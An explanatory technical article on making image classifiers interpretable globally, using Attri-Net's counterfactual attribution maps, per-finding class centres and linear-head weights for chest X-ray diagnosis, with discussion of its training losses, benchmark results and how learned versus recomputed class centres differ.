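# Explaining a whole classifier by its class centres and linear weights

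## Classifiers, linear heads, and local and global explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a chest X-ray as "enlarged heart" or "no enlarged heart". Developers rarely write the sorting rule by hand. They collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels often enough. Image classifiers are usually deep neural networks, which can have tens of millions of these numbers, and nobody can read a decision rule directly from them. Interpretability researchers look for descriptions of these programs that a person can follow.

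One such description of a whole classifier combines the average of what it computes internally for the examples of each class with the weights its last step uses to turn that internal result into an answer. The clearest example is Attri-Net, a chest X-ray classifier that Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*.

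### A representation and a linear head

Most neural classifiers work in two steps. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n$. The list is the representation of the input and each number in it is a feature. The second step, the linear head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Their sum is the logit:

$$z = b + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

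The constant $b$, the intercept, is the logit of an input whose features are all zero. Each product $w_j f_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$, the amount the feature adds to the logit. Training fixes the weights, so they are the same for every input, while the features and their contributions vary between inputs.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns it into a value between 0 and 1:

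$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The sigmoid curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so increasing the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. A linear head followed by a sigmoid is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for questions with two possible answers.

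Because of that curve, a weight has no fixed effect on the probability. Molnar, in *Interpretation*, a textbook page on reading these models, therefore rearranges the formula so that only the weighted sum stands on one side:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = z$$

The odds are $p/(1-p)$, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Each additional unit of a feature adds the same amount to the logit, and so multiplies the odds by the same factor.

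The developer sets a threshold on $p$ to turn it into a yes or a no. The lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* give 0.5 as the typical choice. Sun and colleagues instead pick, for each finding, the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of X-rays with the finding that get a "yes") and specificity (the share without it that get a "no"). An Attri-Net output of 0.4 can therefore count as a "yes" for one finding and a "no" for another.

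### Several findings in one image

Many classifiers choose one category out of several, such as cat, dog or horse. But a single chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) at once, or none of them. Classification problems like this are called multi-label, and the usual approach is to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each finding.

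Attri-Net has a logistic regression for every finding, each with its own weights. It also computes a separate representation of the X-ray for every finding, so the cardiomegaly head and the edema head work from different features of the same image. For a finding $c$ the formula becomes

$$p(y_c = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j^{(c)} f_j^{(c)}(x)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the X-ray and $y_c$ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Sun and colleagues write it without an intercept. They had a practical reason for keeping the findings apart. In their experiments, existing visual explanation techniques tended to highlight similar regions for every finding, sometimes even for a finding that the image did not contain.

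A class centre is the average representation of the examples of a class. Each finding is a separate yes-or-no question with two classes, so it has a positive centre for the X-rays in which the finding is present and a negative centre for those in which it is absent. Five findings therefore give ten centres, and each X-ray counts towards five of them, one per finding. For example, the X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart and clear lungs belongs to the positive group for cardiomegaly and the negative group for edema. The negative group for edema contains every X-ray without edema, including those of patients with other illnesses.

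### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

A local explanation describes why a model gave its output for one input, while a global explanation describes how the model decides over all inputs. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as ends of a scale and places "semi-local" explanations, which cover a group of similar inputs, between them. On this scale, a single class centre is semi-local because it summarises one group. The full set of centres, together with weights that apply to every input, is closer to global.

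Examining local explanations one after another may not give a global view of a classifier. *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* argues that inspecting predictions separately ignores what examples of the same class have in common, and may miss what the model has learned about the class in general. This criticism is about gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Such measurements hold only close to the input at which they were taken.

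Explanations also differ in how they relate to the model's own computation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. LIME, a widely used procedure of this kind, approximates the model's behaviour around a single input with a simpler model. The approximation can look sensible and still be wrong about the original model. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) and by Arun and colleagues (2021) in which explanations stayed the same after the experimenters replaced network weights with random numbers. Such explanations can hardly describe what the network had learned. Xu, Negri and Roth (2026), in *NIMO*, still give the lack of guaranteed fidelity to the model, along with sensitivity to the method's settings, as reasons to prefer models that need no post-hoc procedure.

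An inherently interpretable model is designed to compute its prediction from the same quantities that are shown as its explanation. Sun and colleagues call these models faithful by definition, "because the explanation is the decision mechanism". That would satisfy the principle of explanation accuracy set out by the US standards institute NIST (2021), which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the process that generated the output. But in Attri-Net the guarantee covers only the step from the representation to the probability. The representation itself is produced by a deep network that is no easier to interpret than any other.

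### When the weights are already the description

Some models provide a global explanation without any extra work. In *Example*, Molnar fits a logistic regression that predicts cervical cancer from a few risk factors. The table below shows his weights and applies them to an invented patient who smokes, has been pregnant twice and has had one sexually transmitted disease (STD).

| Feature | Weight | Patient's value | Contribution |
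|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.91 | | −2.91 |
| Hormonal contraceptives (yes = 1) | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Smokes (yes = 1) | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Number of pregnancies | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Number of diagnosed STDs | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Intrauterine device (yes = 1) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | −1.75 |

The sigmoid of −1.75 is about 0.15, so the model gives this patient a probability of 15%. The column of contributions is a local explanation. It shows that most of her increase above the 5% baseline comes from her one diagnosed STD. The column of weights is a global explanation, and it applies to every patient the model scores. Each further STD adds 0.82 to the logit and multiplies the odds by 2.27. A second STD would raise the invented patient's probability from 15% to 28%, while a first would raise the probability from 5% to 11% for a patient with zeros in every row.

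The weights describe the model, not necessarily the disease. Molnar's weight for smoking is 0.26, and its standard error is larger, at 0.37, so a new sample of patients might well have produced a negative weight. The 0.26 is exactly what this model applies to the answer "smokes", but it is weak evidence about what smoking does to the body.

Now suppose the features come from a deep network. The head is still a weighted sum and the weights are still exact, but the row that read "Number of diagnosed STDs, 0.82" now reads "feature 1,317, 0.82", which means nothing to someone who doesn't know the network. The main obstacle is that the features lack a clear meaning, rather than that there are so many of them. Zhang and colleagues count even a linear model with too many features to work through mentally as interpretable, provided it sits "on top of interpretable input representations". Feature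 1,317 fails that condition because training produces features that help to separate the labels, whether or not they match anything that has a name.

A reader of Molnar's table also knows roughly what values the features take, even though the table doesn't list them. For example, they know that a patient's number of pregnancies will be small. This matters because a weight's effect depends on the feature's value. A large weight changes few predictions if its feature is almost always zero, while a modest weight can determine most predictions if its feature is large in every sick patient. The reader doesn't know what feature 1,317 means or what values it usually takes.

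### Putting the averages next to the weights

The proposal is to supply both missing pieces. The classifier computes a representation that people can read, and the developer displays the average representation of each class next to the weights of the linear head. In Attri-Net the representation is an attribution map, an image of the pixel changes that would remove the signs of a finding from the X-ray. The average of many such maps is also an image, and the weights form a coarse grid over the same area. For each finding, a reader can see what the map typically looks like when the finding is present and when it is absent, and how heavily the head weights each region. This works only if the representation is readable, because if nobody knows what feature 1,317 means, its average over all patients with an enlarged heart has no clear meaning either.

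Wen and colleagues proposed class centres in 2016 for face recognition, where pulling each example towards the centre of its class makes the classes easier to tell apart. Sun and colleagues adopted the technique for Attri-Net with the same aim, and the idea of using the centres to explain the whole model began as a by-product. Their 2023 paper, *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, concentrates on local explanations. It mentions in passing that the centres and weights might help to interpret the model globally, and leaves exploring that "to future work". An appendix shows the centres and weights for five diseases from a model they trained on ChestX-ray8, a large public collection of chest X-rays. It offers them as "some global insights" and reports no test of whether a reader could learn anything true from them. The group presented the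 work at Medical Imaging with Deep Learning in 2023, and the proceedings version is dated 2024.

An extended paper followed, as a preprint in June 2024 and in the journal MELBA in October 2025. It moved the global explanation from the appendix to the main claims and tested it for the first time, on a model with a planted fault.

Global explanations are mostly needed by a classifier's developers rather than by the clinicians who use it on patients. A clinician has one X-ray and one output, such as a probability of 0.8 for cardiomegaly, and can use a local explanation to see whether that output depends on the outline of the heart or on something irrelevant. A developer who is about to release the model has no particular patient in mind and wants to know whether it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, if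 one hospital prints a text tag on its X-rays and also supplies most of the X-rays of enlarged hearts, a classifier can score well by detecting the tag, but it will make errors at a hospital that prints no tags. The developer wants to find this problem before the model is used on patients, without having to guess which of many thousands of images would reveal it.

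## Building a classifier that class centres and weights can describe

In most classifiers with a linear head, the weights and the average training features of each class explain very little. They describe how the model decides only if people can interpret the representation, if each feature means the same thing across examples so that averaging makes sense, and if the linear head receives no other input.

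*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of their first paper, compares their model with ResNet50, a standard deep network for images. ResNet50 has a linear head that computes a weighted sum of 2,048 unnamed features, so nobody can interpret their class averages. A person can see which region a post-hoc heat map highlights, but the classifier doesn't use the heat map to reach its output, so an average of many heat maps may not describe any decision.

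B-cos networks, the inherently interpretable models in the same comparison, come closer. A B-cos network computes each prediction as a weighted sum of the input pixels, but the weights depend on the image. Each prediction therefore has its own exact explanation, and the network has no fixed set of weights to show next to a class average. Later work has concentrated on the individual explanations. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (2025) extends B-cos networks to X-rays with several findings and adds anti-aliasing filters that remove artefacts from the explanations.

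Alignment becomes a problem when the representation is an image. Averaging many photos of dogs produces a blur, because the dogs stand in different places and poses. In frontal chest X-rays, the heart and lungs appear in roughly the same place in every patient, so the average still has a recognisable heart region. Sun and colleagues used only the frontal images from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and left out its small number of side views. They suggest that their method may be easier to train where structures are relatively fixed, as in chest X-rays. They leave to future work tests on retina photographs and tissue slides, where structures vary more.

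### The generator and the counterfactual

A network called the generator, $M$, produces Attri-Net's attribution maps. It takes an X-ray $x$ and returns one map $M_c(x)$ for each finding $c$. The map has the same size as the X-ray, and adding the two gives a new image:

$$\hat{x} = x + M_c(x)$$

The new image $\hat{x}$ is a counterfactual, a picture of how the X-ray would look without the finding. For a patient with an enlarged heart, it shows the same ribs and lungs with a smaller heart. The heart is bright on an X-ray and the air-filled lung around it is dark, so the map has large values along the edge of the heart, where bright pixels have to become dark. For a patient with a normal heart, there is nothing to remove, and the map should be almost blank. The linear head uses this difference between large and small changes to classify.

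The generator's last layer adds the X-ray to the network's output, applies tanh and then subtracts the X-ray. Tanh only gives values between −1 and 1, so the counterfactual's brightness stays within a fixed range.

Baumgartner and colleagues proposed such maps in 2018, before Attri-Net, as a way to display the signs of a disease. Their method could not classify, because its user had to know beforehand whether the patient was ill, and it could only compare one disease with healthy patients. They had a good reason to prefer counterfactuals to explanations of an ordinary classifier, which may use only some of the relevant pixels. For example, if edema is visible in both lungs, a classifier can get the right answer from one lung, and an accurate explanation would highlight only that lung, whereas a convincing image of the same patient without edema must show both lungs clear.

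### The discriminator and the penalty on changes

No dataset contains the correct counterfactual for each X-ray, because the same patient was not scanned at the same moment with and without the disease. The generator therefore can't learn from correct answers. Sun and colleagues train it against a second network, the discriminator $D_c$, which gives every image a score. Training adjusts the discriminator to give high scores to real X-rays without the finding and low scores to counterfactuals, by minimising

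$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_c=0}\big[-D_c(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y_c=1}\big[D_c(x + M_c(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y_c=0}$ is the average over X-rays without the finding and $\mathbb{E}_{y_c=1}$ the average over X-rays with it. The generator's adversarial loss pushes the other way, towards counterfactuals with high scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_c=1}\big[-D_c(x + M_c(x))\big]$$

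This version of adversarial training is a Wasserstein GAN. A penalty limits how fast the discriminator's score can change as the image changes. Under that limit, the largest possible gap between the two average scores measures how far the counterfactuals, as a group, are from real X-rays without the finding. The gap shrinks gradually as the counterfactuals improve, so the generator gets useful feedback even while they are poor.

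Comparing groups can also reward the generator for removing features that are only correlated with a disease. For example, patients with enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) may have fluid in their lungs more often than other patients. If the counterfactuals for cardiomegaly kept all that fluid, they would differ as a group from real X-rays without cardiomegaly. The discriminator could use that difference, so training rewards the generator for removing some of the fluid. In their first paper, Sun and colleagues saw some fairly strong attributions outside the boxes that mark the disease. They suspected that the maps included effects that correlate with a finding but aren't part of the rules for grading it.

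The adversarial loss alone would also accept a generator that replaced the whole X-ray with a convincing picture of somebody else. An L1 penalty makes every change costly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=0}\big[\lVert M_c(x)\rVert_1\big] + 1\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=1}\big[\lVert M_c(x)\rVert_1\big]$$

The L1 norm $\lVert M_c(x)\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all pixel changes. A change to an X-ray without the finding is penalised twice as much as the same change to an X-ray with it, because an X-ray without the finding should need almost no change. Sun and colleagues chose the values 2 and 1 after preliminary experiments. The L1 penalty shrinks small changes as strongly as large ones, which leaves much of the map close to zero. A penalty on squared changes would hardly affect the small ones.

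### One generator for all findings

Sun and colleagues produce the maps for the five findings by running the same generator five times, specifying a different finding to remove each time. In preliminary experiments, they had a single network produce all five maps at once, but those maps did not separate the findings well enough.

The instruction is a code with a 1 in the position of the chosen finding and a 0 in the other four. They stretch this code by a factor of 20, to 100 numbers, and pass it through a small network of eight layers. The result controls the generator through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), an operation that follows the convolution layers throughout the network. For each channel $h$, one of the intermediate images inside the generator, AdaIN computes

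$$\text{AdaIN}(h, c) = s_c \, \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + b_c$$

The mean $\mu(h)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(h)$ come from the channel itself, while the scale $s_c$ and the shift $b_c$ depend on the finding. All five findings therefore use the same filters, but a channel that is strong for cardiomegaly can be very weak for edema. The discriminator switches between findings in the same way, so it compares each counterfactual with real X-rays that lack the finding in question.

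### From the map to a probability

A map of 320×320 pixels has 102,400 values, too many for a set of weights that a person could look through. Attri-Net first divides the map into squares of 32×32 pixels and replaces each square with its average. This operation, average pooling, gives a grid of 10×10 values. The linear head has one weight for each cell, so 100 weights per finding and 500 for all five:

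$$p(y_c = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{(c)} \, S_{32}(M_c(x))_{ij}\Big)$$

$S_{32}$ is the pooling step, and $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a cell.

Pooling limits what the weights can express. Each weight applies to one cell, a square a tenth of the image wide, so it can distinguish the edge of the heart from the top of the lung, but not one rib from the space next to it. Changes within a cell can also cancel out. If the generator darkens half of a cell and brightens the other half by the same amount, the map shows an obvious pattern, but the cell's average is zero, so it contributes nothing.

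Without an intercept, a blank map gives a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, even though a blank map should mean that the finding is absent. The probability can fall well below 0.5 only if the map contains changes that count against the finding, which the L1 penalty discourages. The actual software may include an intercept, as layers of this type usually do by default. In either case, each finding has its own threshold, so 0.5 has no special role as a cut-off.

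The signs in the maps are easy to misread. $M$ removes the disease, so its values are negative where an enlarged heart has made the image too bright. Suppose the average in one cell at the edge of the heart is −0.3. To count this as evidence for cardiomegaly, the head needs a negative weight, for example −8, which makes the contribution (−0.3) × (−8) = 2.4. When Sun and colleagues show example maps next to their counterfactuals, they flip the sign of the map so that it shows the disease instead of its removal. The weights then need to be flipped too, because multiplying the flipped value, 0.3, by the original weight would give −2.4 and make the enlarged edge look like evidence against an enlarged heart.

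### The combined loss and the training schedule

The generator minimises a weighted sum of five losses, added up over all findings:

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_c \; 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} + 30\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guid}}$$

The symbol $\varphi$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the generator.

| Loss | Weight | What it rewards |
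|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | 1 | Counterfactuals that look like real X-rays without the finding |
| Classification, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ | 100 | Maps from which the linear head gets the right answer |
| L1 penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ | 100 | Few and small changes |
| Centre loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}$ | 0.01 | Maps close to the centre of their class |
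| Guidance, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guid}}$ (optional) | 30 | Changes inside regions marked by people |

The first paper used the same weights for the first four losses and no guidance. The weights don't show which losses matter most, because the losses have different scales. The centre loss, for example, adds up squared differences over the whole map, so it can have an effect even with a weight of 0.01.

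The classification loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, which grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. It trains the head and the generator together. If the model gives an X-ray with edema a low probability of edema, training changes both the edema weights and the generator, so that the generator's next edema map will be easier for a linear head to classify. The maps are therefore shaped partly by the classification task and aren't neutral pictures of disease.

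For each finding in turn, Sun and colleagues draw a batch of four X-rays with the finding and a batch of four without it. They update the discriminator five times for every generator update, with 100 extra updates at each of the first 25 generator steps and at every hundredth step after that, because a discriminator that lags behind would give the generator poor feedback. The linear heads also get five updates per generator update. Training runs for 100,000 generator steps, or about 600,000 discriminator updates on this schedule, and they keep the version with the best results on the validation data. The first version of Attri-Net trained within 72 hours on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

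### How accurately the model classifies

Forcing every decision through a readable map could make the classifier less accurate. Sun and colleagues tested this on three collections of chest X-rays: CheXpert, ChestX-ray8 and the smaller VinDr-CXR, in which experts marked the location of the findings. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a finding higher than a random one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows the results from the 2024 preprint.

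| Model | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.789 |
| B-cos ResNet50 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| ResNet50 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| Attri-Net with guidance from a few marked images | 0.848 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| B-cos ResNet50 with guidance | 0.839 | 0.754 | 0.828 |

Attri-Net and the black-box ResNet50 have nearly the same AUC on CheXpert and ChestX-ray8. On VinDr-CXR, Attri-Net's AUC is 0.025 higher than ResNet50's but 0.047 lower than B-cos's. Guidance lowers the AUC of both interpretable models on all three datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided models may get some of their accuracy from features unrelated to the findings.

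They call Attri-Net's performance comparable to the state of the art. That is fair for ChestX-ray8, where the best published result they list is 0.790, but generous for CheXpert, where they list an AUC of 0.907 for the baseline published with the dataset and 0.930 for the best competition entry. A model with an AUC of 0.930 ranks 7.0% of the pairs wrongly, while Attri-Net ranks 12.7% wrongly. Their own ResNet50 falls short by about the same amount, so the gap probably comes from how they trained their models rather than from the readable map.

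Small differences between the models also depend on the test images. Sun and colleagues didn't have access to the official test sets for the first paper, so they split the data themselves. On those splits, Attri-Net scored 0.741 on CheXpert, compared with 0.773 for ResNet50, and 0.941 on VinDr-CXR, compared with 0.899. On the official test sets, the gap on CheXpert almost disappeared and both models scored far lower on VinDr-CXR, mainly because its official test set is harder. The evidence supports the claim that the map reduces accuracy only slightly compared with a similar black box, but it doesn't establish which model is better.

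### What each loss adds

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a system to see what each part does. Sun and colleagues trained Attri-Net on ChestX-ray8 with the classification loss alone and then added the other losses one at a time.

Besides the AUC, they measured two properties of the explanations. For class sensitivity, they took four X-rays, only one of which had the finding, arranged their explanations in a grid, and computed the share of all attribution that fell on the X-ray with the finding. The score is 0.25 if attribution is spread evenly across the four X-rays and 1 if it all falls on the right one. Disease sensitivity is the share of attribution that falls inside the region marked for the disease.

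| Losses used | AUC | Class sensitivity | Disease sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.200 |
| + adversarial | 0.765 | 0.665 | 0.211 |
| + L1 penalty | 0.778 | 0.954 | 0.178 |
| + centre loss | 0.779 | 0.951 | 0.158 |
| + guidance | 0.774 | 0.965 | 0.327 |

All five models use the same linear head on a map of the same size, and in all five the weighted map shows exactly how the logit is computed. But with the classification loss alone, more than half of the attribution falls on X-rays without the finding, so a linear head doesn't by itself make the maps readable. The classification loss only requires the weighted sum to be high for one group and low for the other, and the generator can achieve this with any pattern, including one that means nothing to a person. The AUC doesn't show whether the maps are readable. The five models' AUCs differ by at most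 0.023, so a model with unreadable maps can classify almost as well as one with readable maps.

The example maps in the paper show the same thing. Adding the adversarial loss makes them easy to understand, and adding the L1 penalty as well makes them sparser. The centre loss hardly changes them.

The largest jump in class sensitivity, from 0.665 to 0.954, comes from the L1 penalty, which partly trains the model on the measure itself. The penalty weights changes to X-rays without the finding twice as heavily, and class sensitivity is higher when the explanations for those X-rays are blank. The earlier rise from 0.436 to 0.665 is better evidence that the counterfactual constraint improves the maps, because the adversarial loss acts only on X-rays with the finding.

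A map can also respond to the right patients and still highlight the wrong places. Before guidance, the model with a class sensitivity of 0.951 put only 16% of its attribution inside the marked regions. Some of the remaining 84% may fall on real signs of disease that the boxes leave out, but the measure can't separate those from irrelevant features.

### Is the model transparent if the generator is not?

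Attri-Net's five heads contain 500 weights, which would fit on one printed page. But the generator's middle section has six blocks of 256-channel convolutions, and a single 3×3 convolution of that size has about 590,000 weights. A critic can therefore object that Attri-Net has only moved the black box one step back. The head adds up the map transparently, but nobody can read how the generator first recognises that a heart is enlarged and determines how much to change, which is the difficult part.

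The objection matters in practice because every pixel of the map can depend on distant parts of the X-ray. In the earlier example, a hospital's text tag appears on many X-rays of enlarged hearts. A generator could detect the tag in the corner and darken the edge of the heart. The map would look like a typical case of cardiomegaly and the head's arithmetic would be exact, but the explanation would leave out the tag, which was the reason for the decision.

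But the generator can't draw an arbitrary map, because adding the map to the X-ray has to produce a believable X-ray without the finding. This ties the map to visible changes in the patient's own image. In the example, few X-rays without cardiomegaly carry the tag. The discriminator would easily recognise a counterfactual that still contained it, so the generator has to remove the tag as well, and the tag then appears in the map. A person can also check the result by looking at the X-ray, the map and the counterfactual side by side, which is impossible with feature 1,317 of a ResNet50.

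The constraint also fixes the size of the changes. Without it, the generator could make every map ten times fainter while the head made every weight ten times larger. The predictions would stay the same, the L1 penalty would fall, and none of the five losses would penalise the larger weights. The adversarial loss prevents this for X-rays with the finding, since a heart that has shrunk by only a tenth of the necessary amount still looks enlarged.

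This is a good reply, but it isn't a guarantee. The adversarial loss is one term among several, so training can make the counterfactuals slightly worse if that improves classification. The loss also compares groups of images, so it can't ensure that any particular patient's counterfactual is right. And the discriminator can only penalise differences it detects. Suppose the generator darkens all 1,024 pixels of a cell by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about one grey level out of 256, which nobody would notice in the counterfactual. With a weight of −200, this change adds 2 to the logit and raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88. Darkening 17 of those pixels by 0.6 would leave a visible mark, but the L1 penalty and the pooled average would be almost the same.

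A faint change like this is hard to see in the map but easy to see once the map is multiplied by the weights. Attri-Net's local explanations show this product for a single X-ray. A developer looking at the average maps of a class also needs the weights, because a region that looks blank in the average can still decide many predictions if its weight is large.

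## Computing the class centres

A developer can get the average maps by learning the centres while the model trains, or by freezing the finished model and averaging its maps in one pass over the data. Sun and colleagues learn them during training, using the centre loss from face recognition. Averaging afterwards is worth doing even if the model already has learned centres, because it gives the true mean and works for any classifier with a readable representation.

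### Learning the centres during training

In the original version by Wen and colleagues, every class $j$ has a centre $v_j$, a list of numbers as long as the representation. For a batch of $m$ examples with representations $f_i$ and labels $y_i$, the centre loss is half the sum of the squared distances between the examples and the centres of their classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert f_i - v_{y_i} \rVert_2^2$$

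Training reduces this loss from both sides. The network changes so that its representations move towards the centres, and the centres move towards the representations. Wen and colleagues update the centres with the rule

$$v_j \leftarrow v_j - \eta \, \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = j} (v_j - f_i)}{1 + n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$ in the batch and $\eta$ is the step, a number between 0 and 1. Because of the division by the count, a common class doesn't move its centre much further than a rare one. The added 1 prevents a division by zero when a class is missing from the batch.

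In Attri-Net, the positive centre $v_c^{+}$ and the negative centre $v_c^{-}$ of a finding $c$ are images as large as the X-ray:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=0}\big[\lVert M_c(x) - v_c^{-} \rVert_2^2\big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=1}\big[\lVert M_c(x) - v_c^{+} \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The centre loss can't train a classifier by itself, because it is zero when all examples have the same representation and all centres coincide with it. *pytorch-center-loss* (KaiyangZhou, 2018), an implementation of the loss, includes the log of a training run on handwritten digits. During the first pass through the data, the centre loss fell to 0.000000, but the classifier then recognised only 10.32% of the test digits, about as many as by guessing. After 30 passes, the classifier recognised 98.51%, and the centre loss had risen to about 0.1. A low centre loss therefore only means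 that the examples lie close to their centres, and the classes may still overlap.

Learning the centres takes almost no extra computation and lets a developer watch them change during training. The centre loss also makes each class more compact, so its average is more like the individual examples. Attri-Net seems to benefit little from this compactness, since adding the centre loss hardly changed its accuracy or its maps in the ablation.

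### A learned centre is a running average

Attri-Net updates its centres by stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to a centre is the difference between the centre and $\bar{m}$, the average map of the four X-rays in the current batch. One update is therefore

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,(v - \bar{m}) = (1-\eta)\,v + \eta\,\bar{m}$$

After $T$ updates from a starting value $v_0$, the centre is

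$$v_T = \eta \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (1-\eta)^k\, \bar{m}_{T-k} + (1-\eta)^T v_0$$

The weight of a batch shrinks with every later update. Sun and colleagues give a step of 0.1, so the latest batch has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. The last ten batches account for $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of the weight, and the last fifty, which contain only 200 X-rays, account for 99.5%. If the step is really 0.1, Sun and colleagues overstate the coverage when they write that the centres "capture the average patterns of attribution maps across the entire training set".

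The actual step may be 0.001 instead of 0.1. The centre loss has a weight of 0.01 in the total loss, and if the software computes the centre's gradient from the total loss, that weight also scales the gradient. KaiyangZhou's code prevents this by dividing the centre's gradient by the loss weight. TorchEEG, a software library for classifying brain signals, leaves the loss weight out of the formula for the centre's gradient. The Attri-Net papers don't specify whether the weight affects their step, but they follow Wen and colleagues, whose update rule doesn't contain the loss weight, which suggests a step of 0.1. Anyone can check whether the weight affects the centre's gradient in the public code, Attri-Net-V2.

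| | Step 0.1 | Step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the last 10 updates | 65% | 1% |
| Weight of the last 1,000 updates | almost 100% | 63% |
| Plain average with the same random error | 76 X-rays | about 8,000 X-rays |

The last row assumes that the generator stays the same and that every batch is a new random draw. With a step of 0.1, the random error in each pixel of the centre is about 11% of the standard deviation between patients. This is small enough for the centre to look right, because a large bright region will show up in almost any set of 76 X-rays. The centre is less reliable for rare patterns. If 2% of the X-rays with a finding carry a text tag, there is a 45% chance that none of the last 40 has one, and the centre may then barely show the tag. But if one of the four X-rays in the last batch has a tag, that image makes up 2.5% of the centre.

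A smaller step reduces the random error but introduces another error, because the generator changes throughout training. A centre that averages over 1,000 updates mixes maps from at least 1,000 versions of the generator, rather than only from the one the developer will release. If the developer releases the version with the best validation results, which may come from well before the end of training, the centres must come from that same point in training.

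Guidance can also distort the learned centre. Sun and colleagues found that the maps improved when they showed X-rays with marked regions more often, making them a tenth of the training examples. For cardiomegaly in ChestX-ray8, they had 54 such X-rays, which would then carry about a tenth of the weight in the learned centre, although they come from a much smaller share of the patients.

### Averaging the maps of a frozen model

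The alternative avoids all of these problems. The developer stops training, runs every X-ray through the finished generator and averages the maps in each group:

$$v_c^{+} = \frac{1}{N_c^{+}} \sum_{x:\, y_c = 1} M_c(x)$$

$N_c^{+}$ is the number of X-rays with the finding, and the negative centre uses the X-rays without it. The computer needs to store only a running total for each group, not the individual maps. If the developer wants the spread, the computer also stores a second total of the squared values.

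Computing the class centres takes little computing time compared with training. A pass over all 108,948 images in ChestX-ray8 needs about 545,000 runs of the generator, five for each image, while the discriminator updates alone needed about 2.4 million runs during training. A random sample is often enough, since the average of 2,000 maps has a random error of only about 2% of the standard deviation between patients.

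The developer can then compare the recomputed centre with the learned one, by subtracting one image from the other to see where they differ and applying the linear head to both to see how much the difference changes the logit. Pooling and the linear head only multiply and add, so the logit of the recomputed centre, which is the true mean map, is exactly the average logit of the X-rays in the group. If that average is 2.0 and the learned centre gives 1.4, the learned centre misses part of what the model typically responds to. When the two centres differ, the recomputed one is the right one to publish.

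The comparison also reveals mistakes that are hard to find by reading the settings. For example, software might average the squared differences over all 102,400 pixels instead of summing them. A nominal step of 0.1 would then become about 0.000001, and even after 100,000 updates the centre would have moved less than a tenth of the way from its starting value to the mean.

### Choosing the examples

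Sun and colleagues group the X-rays by their true labels, but a developer could also group them by the model's predictions. Suppose the model detects 80 of 100 enlarged hearts, and the maps average −0.3 at the edge of the heart for the detected patients and −0.05 for the missed ones. Grouped by true label, the positive centre is −0.25 there. Grouping by prediction leaves out the 20 missed patients and adds the false alarms. If 40 false alarms average −0.2, the value becomes −0.27.

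When the X-rays are grouped by their true labels, a clear difference between the two centres is evidence that the model's maps respond to something that goes along with the finding. True labels also keep the groups the same when the developer moves the threshold. Grouping by prediction seems closer to the purpose of a global explanation, since it describes what the model's "yes" cases look like. But every X-ray in the "yes" group then has a logit above the threshold, so the centres would differ even if the predictions had nothing to do with the disease. If there are enough X-rays, it is worth averaging the false alarms and the missed cases separately to see what misleads the model and what it overlooks.

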